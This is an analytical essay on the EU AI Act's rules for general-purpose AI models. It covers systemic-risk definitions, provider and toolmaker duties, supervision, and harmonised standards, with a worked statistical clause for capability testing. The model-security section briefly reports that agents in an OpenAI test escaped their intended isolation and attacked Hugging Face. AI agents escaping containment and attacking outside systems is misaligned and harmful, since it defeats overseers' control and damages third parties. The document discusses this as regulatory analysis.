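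A provider that uses the exemption must still register the system, and national authorities can ask to see its written reasoning. Outsiders can see in the register which exemption the provider chose, but since Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 shortened the entry, the provider no longer has to summarise there why it thinks the exemption applies.

Levy and Perl object that no major AI law specifies how much risk is acceptable. In aviation, by contrast, a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours of operation. Levy and Perl propose that an authority set a maximum failure rate for an AI system and the conditions in which it must hold. A statistical test would then estimate an upper bound on the actual rate.

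This could work well for the X-ray classifier. An authority could set a maximum rate of missed tumours for each type of scanner, and the company could test against it without revealing how the network works. It would work less well for hiring, because people disagree about who the best applicant is. It would also do little about the dangers that model duties address, because the proposed test measures random errors and leaves out deliberate attacks.

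Self-assessment is also a weakness of the model rules, since providers decide which tier their own models fall into. But the AI Office receives their reasoning without having to ask for it, whereas a national authority may never look at the documentation for a CV-sorting system.

### Which risks count as systemic

The model rules have a different gap, which comes from the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). A risk has to meet three conditions:

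- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society.
- It can spread at scale through the products that other companies build.

Since high-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models, the word "specific" narrows the definition most. Hacker and colleagues give three readings of the word. For example, an old model might raise a criminal group's chance of a successful cyberattack from 1% to 2%, while a frontier model might raise it to 6%.

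| What must be specific to advanced models? | Is the frontier model's cyber risk systemic? | Is hiring bias systemic if old and new models are equally biased? |
|---|---|---|
| The type of risk | No, because old models also help attackers | No |
| A significantly higher level of risk | Yes, because the increase is five points instead of one | No |
| Only the underlying ability, which weaker models may share | Yes | Yes |

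Hacker and colleagues would prefer the broadest reading, in the last row, but conclude that the reading based on the level of risk fits the Act best. In its guidelines, the Commission also assumes that high-impact capabilities are more than general skills such as writing text.

They still think that large-scale discrimination qualifies. The evidence on whether larger models are more biased is mixed, but advanced models have more users and more uses, so the same bias can harm more people. Their case for including false information is weaker, because newer models generally make fewer errors. In one comparison they cite, the error rate fell from 40% for GPT-3.5 to 29% for GPT-4. Each error may do more harm if a better model makes it more convincing, but this depends on the situation. Ordinary chatbots also fall outside most high-risk uses, so persistent false answers can be left out of both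 sets of rules.

Hacker and colleagues call tying systemic risk to the most advanced models a conceptual error. Image models far behind the frontier have produced sexual images of real people on a large scale. Under the definition, a model can also lose its systemic-risk status when rivals release better ones, even if just as many people use it and the risk hasn't changed. They also object to the condition about the EU market, because it fits poorly with harm to privacy or democracy unless "market" includes the rights that EU law protects within it.

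Focusing on frontier models is defensible when the danger is misuse, because restricting a new model prevents little harm if anyone can download an old one that helps equally well with an attack. But this argument fails for discrimination. Every additional employer that adopts a biased model creates new victims, whether or not an equally biased model already exists.

Hacker and colleagues propose defining systemic risk without reference to the frontier and stating separately which models Article 55 covers. Legislators could then keep a compute threshold to spare small companies or save the AI Office work, without implying that weaker models are safe. But the change would widen what covered providers have to assess, adding costs and uncertainty. Listing discrimination among the Code's specified risks would be a smaller first step, but a provider could still object that the Code can't widen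 the legal definition.

### Where the two sets of rules meet

A toolmaker gets general information from the model's provider under Article 53. Article 25(4) also requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the toolmaker needs. Since July 2026, the Act has listed breaches of this duty as grounds for a fine.

The duty to have a written agreement exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, but not suppliers of free and open-source GPAI models. Read literally, it requires a company that downloads an open-weight model for a hiring tool to have a written agreement with the model's developer, who may not know the company exists. Such agreements will be hard to arrange for a model with thousands of users.

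Even a good agreement has limits because, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, a model's provider can't foresee every risk that arises when someone adds tools and connects the model to other systems. The toolmaker knows the setting but often lacks the expertise to explain the model's behaviour. If the provider updates the model and the gap between men and women on the shortlist doubles, the toolmaker has to notice the change and work out its cause. The agreement should therefore require the provider to give notice of updates and keep the old version available long enough for the toolmaker to compare the two.

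**Becoming a provider by accident.** Under Article 25(1), a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the supermarket chain stops paying for the hiring tool and tells a general chatbot to rank applicants. Its position depends on what the chatbot's provider has said:

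| What the chatbot's provider has said | Who is the provider of the high-risk system? | Must the chatbot's provider help? |
|---|---|---|
| It advertises the chatbot for all kinds of work, including recruitment | The chatbot's provider, on the Commission's reading | It bears the main duties itself |
| It doesn't intend high-risk uses but hasn't clearly ruled out such changes | The supermarket | Yes, with documentation, known limitations and technical access |
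| It has clearly and consistently ruled out high-risk uses | The supermarket | No |

The Commission's strict reading might rarely produce the middle case, because the outcome in the last row gives chatbot providers a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses everywhere. That is fair if customers respect the exclusion, but a small employer that ignores it could have to complete a full conformity assessment for software it can't inspect. Providers could prevent many such cases by having the software warn users or refuse when they ask it to rank applicants.

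Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises an AI system if the same company or corporate group made both the system and its GPAI model. If the model developer in the first case sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the tool, while the supermarket would still answer to a national authority.

There are exceptions for critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, regulated products such as medical devices, and some systems from law enforcement, border authorities and financial institutions. National authorities would therefore supervise a diagnostic tool even if its maker had built it on its own frontier model. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines, whoever made the model.

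The AI Office has more explicit powers over these systems than over models. It can inspect business premises in the EU and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €274,000 a day for a company with an annual turnover of €2 billion. Under the Act, a company that sells both a model and a hiring tool could face daily penalties for withholding files about the tool, but not for withholding files about the model.

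Putting the model and the tool under one authority makes it easier to trace a biased ranking back to the model. When different companies make them, a national authority may find the bias while the AI Office holds the Model Report, so the two authorities need to share evidence. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that incident reports for high-risk systems and for models with systemic risk also use separate templates. Someone therefore has to recognise when two reports describe the same fault.

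### Combining the designs

Legislators could combine the two designs in three steps: a compute filter, then a capability test, then duties that depend on use.

If each step applied only to models that passed the one before, an X-ray classifier would fail the compute step and its maker would not be bound by the duties that protect patients. Duties that depend on use therefore have to apply to every system in a listed category, whatever model it uses.

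Linking the steps would help if results from one reduced the work in the next. Suppose 200 companies build hiring tools on one model and each spends €50,000 testing for bias, for a total of €10 million. If the model's provider spent €400,000 on common tests and shared the results, each toolmaker might need to spend only €20,000 testing its own product, bringing the total to €4.4 million. The toolmakers would still have to test their own instructions and selection criteria, because a model that treats applicants fairly in the common tests can rank them unfairly when given a badly chosen criterion.

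The results of capability tests could also determine which uses need extra safeguards. A provider whose model can break into company networks might have to check the identity of customers who want to build autonomous agents with it, but not of those who use it to summarise documents. This would be more precise than one rule for all customers. However, customers could lie about their plans, so the provider would still need to monitor how they used the model.

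The ban on non-consensual sexual images already combines capability with a particular harm, because it doesn't depend only on what the provider intended. Legislators could take the same approach to other harms that are easy to recognise in a system's output. It would work less well for hiring, because someone usually has to compare thousands of rankings to tell whether the tool is unfair.

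## What harmonised European standards could add

The AI Act sets goals for both high-risk systems and models but leaves much of the technical detail to other documents. For high-risk systems, harmonised standards are supposed to supply that detail. Model providers instead have the Code of Practice, which leaves important choices to each company, such as where a risk tier begins or how many test tasks are enough. A European standard could settle some of these choices for every provider and would carry more legal weight than the Code.

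### How a standard gains legal force

Since 1985, the EU has limited many of its product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) governs the procedure, which the European Commission described in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

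1. **Request.** The Commission asks one or more of the three recognised standardisation organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a standard, and specifies which legal requirements it should cover.
2. **Drafting.** A committee of experts, appointed by national standards bodies, writes the text by consensus. Commission officials can attend and advise, but they don't draft or vote.
3. **Public enquiry.** Interested parties can comment on the draft before it becomes final.
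4. **Assessment.** The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and the request.
5. **Citation.** If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

Following the standard has no special legal effect until it is cited, when the presumption of conformity begins. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can still object that the standard doesn't fully meet the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it.

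In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission explains that the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. For example, if a cited standard sets out how to estimate a model's success rate in a cyber test, a provider that follows the standard doesn't have to defend the method. If the AI Office thinks the provider has still fallen short of its duties, the office has to prove it.

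The presumption applies only to the duties that the standard covers, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*. A provider that follows a security standard gains no advantage in a dispute about incident reports. The AI Office can still demand documents from the provider and test its model.

For models, Article 40 also covers only Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter V (Articles 53 to 55). The compute threshold and the duty to notify the Commission are in Section 1. A provider could therefore follow a standard on counting compute perfectly and still gain no presumption that it was right not to notify.

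### The Code, standards and common specifications

If standardisation fails, the Commission can write the technical rules itself as common specifications, adopted in an implementing act. *Article 41* of the AI Act sets out when it may do so and what effect the specifications have.

| | Code of Practice | Harmonised standard | Common specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Independent experts, with the AI Office's support | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI | The Commission, subject to a vote by member states |
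| What has to come first | No request for a standard | A request from the Commission | A request for a standard that hasn't produced a suitable one |
| What a provider gains by following it | A recognised way to show compliance | Presumption of conformity, once cited | Presumption of conformity |
| What a provider must do if it doesn't follow it | Show another adequate means of compliance | Show another adequate means of compliance | Justify a solution that is at least equivalent |
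| When its role ends | When a harmonised standard is published | When the Commission withdraws the reference | When the Commission cites a standard on the same duties |
| Available for GPAI models now? | Yes | No | No |

The Commission's FAQ calls the presumption "unique to harmonised standards", but Article 41 gives common specifications the same effect.

The Commission can adopt common specifications only if it has first requested a standard and either no organisation accepted the request, or the standard was late, didn't adequately protect fundamental rights, or didn't match the request. The Commission must also expect that no suitable standard will be cited within a reasonable time. It therefore can't adopt common specifications for models without first requesting model standards.

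Articles 53 and 55 let providers rely on the Code "until a harmonised standard is published", which could mean either publication by CEN and CENELEC or citation by the Commission. In the first case, providers could have neither the Code nor a presumption of conformity to rely on while the Commission was still assessing the standard.

It is also unclear what happens if a standard covers only one duty. On a literal reading, a short standard on report formats could stop providers from relying on any of the Code's ten safety commitments. A more sensible reading is that providers can still use the Code for every duty that no cited standard covers. Article 56 supports this reading because it requires the AI Office to encourage changes to codes in light of emerging standards, which would make little sense if the first standard replaced the whole Code. The Commission could remove the doubt by stating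 this reading in its guidelines before it requests any standards.

### Where the work stands

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent them its first AI standardisation request, M/593, in 2023, before the Act was final. In 2025 it replaced that request with an amended one, M/613, for high-risk systems. The work covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and conformity assessment.

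JTC 21 has run late. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. A year later, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned by the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. The Commission had not yet cited any standards for the AI Act. These delays helped persuade legislators to postpone the high-risk rules.

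In February 2026, the Commission had no plans for common specifications but was prepared to fill gaps with guidance. According to a spring version of its FAQ, it expected CEN and CENELEC to publish the first standards during 2026 and would then begin its own assessment.

Adopting an existing international standard would be faster, but the Commission has already rejected one. It concluded that ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, could not satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system because its aim and its concept of risk were too different from the Act's. An international standard on testing frontier models could fail for the same reason if its purpose were to protect the company using it instead of the public.

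No standardisation request or work item for GPAI models is publicly known as of early December 2026. The Commission's FAQ and its reply to the Ombudsman both describe the work as concerning high-risk systems. New work outside the existing request also stopped in September 2025, which would have ruled out a voluntary project on models at that time.

This seems inconsistent with Article 40, which requires the Commission to issue requests "without undue delay", including for the model duties "as applicable". The Act entered into force more than two years ago. Under the same article, the Commission must also request documents on the energy-efficient development of GPAI models, which isn't among the ten areas. "As applicable" gives the Commission some discretion, and there was a practical case for waiting while JTC 21 struggled with the work it already had, though that case is stronger for some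 duties than for others.

### Which duties are ready

The European Commission's checklist for assessing standards is a good test of whether a subject is ready to be standardised. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and it should not interpret the law. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company.

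That last criterion can't be absolute, because the Commission has itself requested a standard on providers' quality management. Experts who can't yet agree on a required result may still agree on a process standard, which sets out the steps a company must take and the records it must keep.

| Duty | Assessment | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | Ready | Some disputes are legal, not technical |
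| Report format | Ready | The Act itself doesn't mention Model Reports |
| Incident classes | Process standard only | The legal definition is unclear |
| Evaluation method | Process standard for good testing, too early to fix the tests | Tests go out of date quickly |
| Evaluator competence | Process standard for working methods, too early for independence | The AI Office is still developing its own criteria |
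| Model security | Ready for basic controls, too early for the strongest threats | Little experience of containing very capable models |

**Compute accounting** is the most mathematical of these subjects. A standard could specify how to measure chip utilisation, which parameters to count in a sparse model and how to keep an itemised account. Two engineers with the same logs should then get almost the same answer, which would make the present 30% margin unnecessary for finished runs. But the Commission, not a standards committee, should decide whether a company can exclude synthetic data from the count by publishing it, because that decision changes who has to obey the law.

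A compute standard would also have a modest legal effect, because it could support the presumption of conformity only for the documentation that Article 53 requires, which includes the compute used for training. The Commission could act more directly by setting methods of measurement and calculation for this documentation in a delegated act under Article 53(5). That would probably be faster than asking CEN and CENELEC for a standard.

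Report format is the best subject for a first standardisation request. The Code already lists what a Model Report must contain, but a standard could make the reports easier to compare. It could require every provider to state, in the same order, the number of tasks, the attempts per task, the tools used, how refusals were treated and the uncertainty of the result. Experts could agree on a format even if they disagreed about which models are safe. The AI Office's small evaluation unit could then compare two companies' cyber tiers without first working out what each company had measured. To gain legal effect, the standard would have to refer to the test documentation that the Act requires, since the Model Report exists only in the Code.

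**Incident classes** look ready to standardise because the Code sets deadlines for different kinds of harm and the Commission has a reporting template. A process standard could tell companies how to log an event, estimate its severity and link it to related events. That guidance would have helped with the attack on Hugging Face. A standard couldn't settle whether a provider has to report what an unreleased model does, because that depends on the exemption for research and testing.

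Experts could standardise how testers evaluating a model choose tasks, draw out its full ability, check transcripts and report uncertainty. They shouldn't write a particular benchmark into the standard, because results on a saturated benchmark, as HumanEval may already be, provide almost no information. It is also too early to standardise a method for detecting whether a model recognises that it is being tested, since no existing method is conclusive.

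**Evaluator competence** is the worst fit for the checklist, which discourages requirements about an organisation's competence. Other fields do have competence standards, such as ISO/IEC 17025 for testing and calibration laboratories. An equivalent for AI evaluators could cover record-keeping, staff training and the protection of confidential material. A standard on independence should wait until the AI Office has finished its scoring criteria and used them on evaluators for a year or two.

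Standards for **model security** can borrow from ordinary information security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, which have existed for years. Experts already know how to restrict who can copy a file, such as a model's weights, and how to record each access. A standard could even turn the Code's description of the minimum outside attacker into a test, in which a provider hires a team with the same skills, time and budget. Methods for containing the model itself are less well established. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a test in which OpenAI had meant to isolate them, so a standard based on common practice in mid-2026 could have endorsed methods that had just failed.

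### A Code measure as a testable clause

The Code requires testers to use enough tasks but doesn't say how many, so two competent reviewers could disagree about whether a test used enough. In the worked example of cyber tiers, the company placed its model below the 25% threshold for Tier 2 based on 2 successes in 20 attempts, but the Commission's later test on 200 systems showed that this placement was wrong.

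A standard could replace "enough tasks" with a clause like this:

A harmonised standard could set requirements for providers that use a success rate to place a model below a capability tier. Before testing, the provider would have to record the tier's threshold, the full set of tasks, the tools and the number of attempts per task. The tester would have to choose tasks from that set at random and use a version of the model that doesn't refuse them, or count each refusal as a success if no such version exists. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would have to be below the threshold. The tester would also have to keep the transcripts and software that another tester needs to repeat the test.

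The standard would also have to name a formula for the upper limit, because different formulas give different answers for small samples. The Wilson method is a common choice:

U = [p + z²/2n + z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With a threshold of 25%, the clause gives these results:

| Successes | Observed rate | Upper limit | Does the model meet the clause? |
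|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 10% | 30% | No |
| 4 of 40 | 10% | 23% | Yes |
| 20 of 200 | 10% | 15% | Yes |
| 64 of 200 | 32% | 39% | No |

The company's original test would have failed, and the company would have known this before release. Doubling the number of systems to 40 could have been enough to pass, so the clause doesn't require every provider to run 200 tasks. A provider whose model is far below the threshold can stop testing early.

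The drafters of the clause would also have to decide what "threshold" means, which the Code's wording leaves unclear. The company applied a safety margin, so it treated Tier 2 as reached at 20% rather than 25%. If "threshold" means 20%, then 4 successes out of 40 are no longer enough to show that the model is below it, because the upper limit is 23%.

The clause does well on most of the checklist. It concerns the model rather than the company's staff, another tester can repeat the test, and the result leaves little room for argument. But the clause doesn't guarantee a good test, because a provider could fill the set with nearly impossible tasks, or use 200 systems so similar that they provide little more information than one. The AI Office would still have to judge whether the tasks represent the risk and whether 25% is a sensible threshold for the tier.

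### Is standard-setting too slow for AI?

European standards take six years on average. If the Commission requested one for AI models in early 2027, it could expect the standard in early 2033. If compute doubled every six months, the largest training runs would by then use about 4,000 times as much as they do now. According to KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*, the Commission counts long delays in standard-setting among the ten biggest barriers in the single market. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, adds that the current system has adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies, particularly software.

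On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation. Its main measures to save time, as EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes them, are:

- clearer deadlines for the standards that the Commission requests;
- interim documents that companies can use to support conformity while experts finish the full standard;
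- wider use of technical specifications from outside the system, under certain conditions;
- contributions from other standards bodies when a need is urgent or highly specialised;
- clearer rules on common specifications as a fallback.

The Commission estimates that the changes would cut the average time to four years. That would still be too slow for anything tied to the current frontier, since compute would grow about 250-fold in the meantime. The Parliament and the Council also have to agree on the proposal before it can take effect.

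Interim documents could make the most difference for models. A provider could start using an agreed report format while experts still argued about evaluation methods. Opening the system to other bodies could also help, because much of the expertise in testing frontier models is outside CEN and CENELEC. In *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, a Greek organisation for open technologies, considers this perhaps the proposal's most important change and points out that many leading software standards already come from bodies without official EU recognition. For frontier AI, the Commission would have to make sure that such a body didn't depend on the few companies whose models the standard would cover.

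Common specifications are more controversial. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ reports that critics fear they could be used to bypass normal standard-setting, and notes that a separate legislative package, Omnibus IV, contains a different procedure for them. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) warns in *Common Specifications* that adopting them before the wider reform risks fragmentation, and that nobody has resolved who holds the copyright. These are good reasons to coordinate the two laws, but weaker reasons to rule out common specifications for models, which may have no standard for years.

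Choosing a standard's content carefully could help more than drafting it faster. The clause on confidence intervals would work just as well for a model trained with 4,000 times as much compute, because it doesn't name a benchmark or a level of ability. A standard could set rules like this one and leave the task lists to a separate document that the AI Office updates every six months.

### Who writes the rules

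Many of the people who know how to test or secure frontier models work for the companies that sell them. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, argues that European standard-setting on AI is already heavily skewed towards the technology industry. It objects that companies are writing the rules for their own products in private, including rules meant to protect fundamental rights.

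The European Commission disputes that industry dominates JTC 21. It cites a 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the committee's experts. It also defends a central role for industry, arguing that the work needs technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards.

The questionnaire is inconclusive. The Commission acknowledges that it has no official statistics, and the membership list doesn't show where the experts work. An "independent" expert could be a consultant with technology companies as clients, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to disclose whom they represent. Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence, because a large company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for three years, while a charity may be able to afford only some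 of them.

The EU tries to offset this by funding groups that represent other interests. On average, it gives the consumer organisation ANEC €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, but this has to cover their work on every kind of standard. Small firms have real influence in JTC 21 because their organisation, Small Business Standards, leads the working group on risk management and quality management. Small Business Standards and two other groups still called for stronger representation of small firms in their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, though they welcomed the reform's aims.

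The October proposal would strengthen the duty to include small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities. According to ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, it would also require standards bodies to publish a list of everyone who helps develop each standard. That would let outsiders check the competing claims about JTC 21. The proposal wouldn't create more independent experts on frontier models, so it would make sense to base a standard for models on the Code, which independent experts wrote.

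Broad participation and speed can conflict in standards work. CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* presents the consumer organisation's view that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. This is another reason to start with report formats, since a biased choice of table columns does less harm than a biased choice of safety threshold.

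### Should a private body decide what risk is acceptable?

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it can't interfere with the technical content of a standard if the procedure and content meet the legal requirements. Leaving technical content to these organisations works well when a law says that a ladder must be safe and engineers calculate how much weight it should bear. It works less well for a model that adds a 1% chance of a major cyberattack. Engineers can estimate that probability, but they have no special authority to decide whether the public should accept the risk.

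The AI Office can ask a company that sets a weak tier under the Code to justify the choice. If a cited standard contained the same tier, every provider could use it and gain a presumption of conformity, so the AI Office would have to prove that following the standard wasn't enough.

Defenders of the system can point out that the Commission writes the request and can refuse citation, and that the Parliament and member states can object afterwards. A standard that gives fundamental rights too little protection can also justify common specifications. Defenders can also argue that a committee that has to hold a public enquiry would involve more people than the present system, in which each provider sets its own tiers under the Code.

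These controls would catch a standard that plainly contradicts the Act. They are less useful against a threshold that is too lenient, because the Act contains no number to compare it with. ANEC holds that standardisation should remain a technical tool that follows political decisions, which suggests a workable division of labour for models. The standard would specify how to measure a model's success rate and the uncertainty around it. The Commission would decide in public whether any level of ability should trigger particular safeguards, and the Parliament and Council could object. Until it decided, providers would continue to propose and defend their own tiers.

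### Paid access and the courts

Standards bodies sell their documents, so people may have to pay to read rules that have legal effects. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have changed what the public can demand.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law once its reference was in the Official Journal, so the court could interpret it. The court also relied on the fact that the Commission monitors the drafting in detail and checks the result. The Commission has since revised its template for standardisation requests and its internal guidance on citation, and it now cites standards in the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation.

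Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, and it refused. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the court found an overriding public interest in disclosure. Fortuna (2024) reported for Euronews that the ruling could curb a lucrative business for standards organisations. If they lose that income, companies or the EU budget may have to pay for more of the drafting.

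The October proposal provides for free access to standards through dedicated repositories, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The price of a standard hardly matters to the developer of a frontier model, but it matters more to a university team or small downstream company that wants to check whether the developer followed the standard.

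Even with free access to the finished text, the public can't see how the experts arrived at it. JTC 21's working documents are confidential, and its code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about one another. The European Commission argues that *Public.Resource.Org* doesn't apply to drafts, agendas or minutes, because they have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, disagrees with that reading of the judgment. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that the court had taken no position on documents from the drafting process or lists of participants.

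The European Ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. On 27 November 2026, she asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She can't force the Commission to comply, but at the time of her request legislators were considering a reform that would make some of the same information public.

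Judicial review remains difficult even with full access. Someone who thinks a standard is too weak would probably have to challenge the Commission's decision to cite it, and the EU courts normally hear such cases only from those the decision directly affects. A provider that had to meet a strict standard might qualify, but a campaign group worried about a lenient one usually wouldn't and would have to persuade a member state or the Parliament to object instead.

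The Commission could make standard-setting for models more open without waiting for the reform. Its request for high-risk standards already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have involved small companies and civil society. A request for model standards could also ask them to publish each expert's employer and a summary of each meeting. CEN and CENELEC could refuse the request, but that would meet one of the conditions for common specifications.
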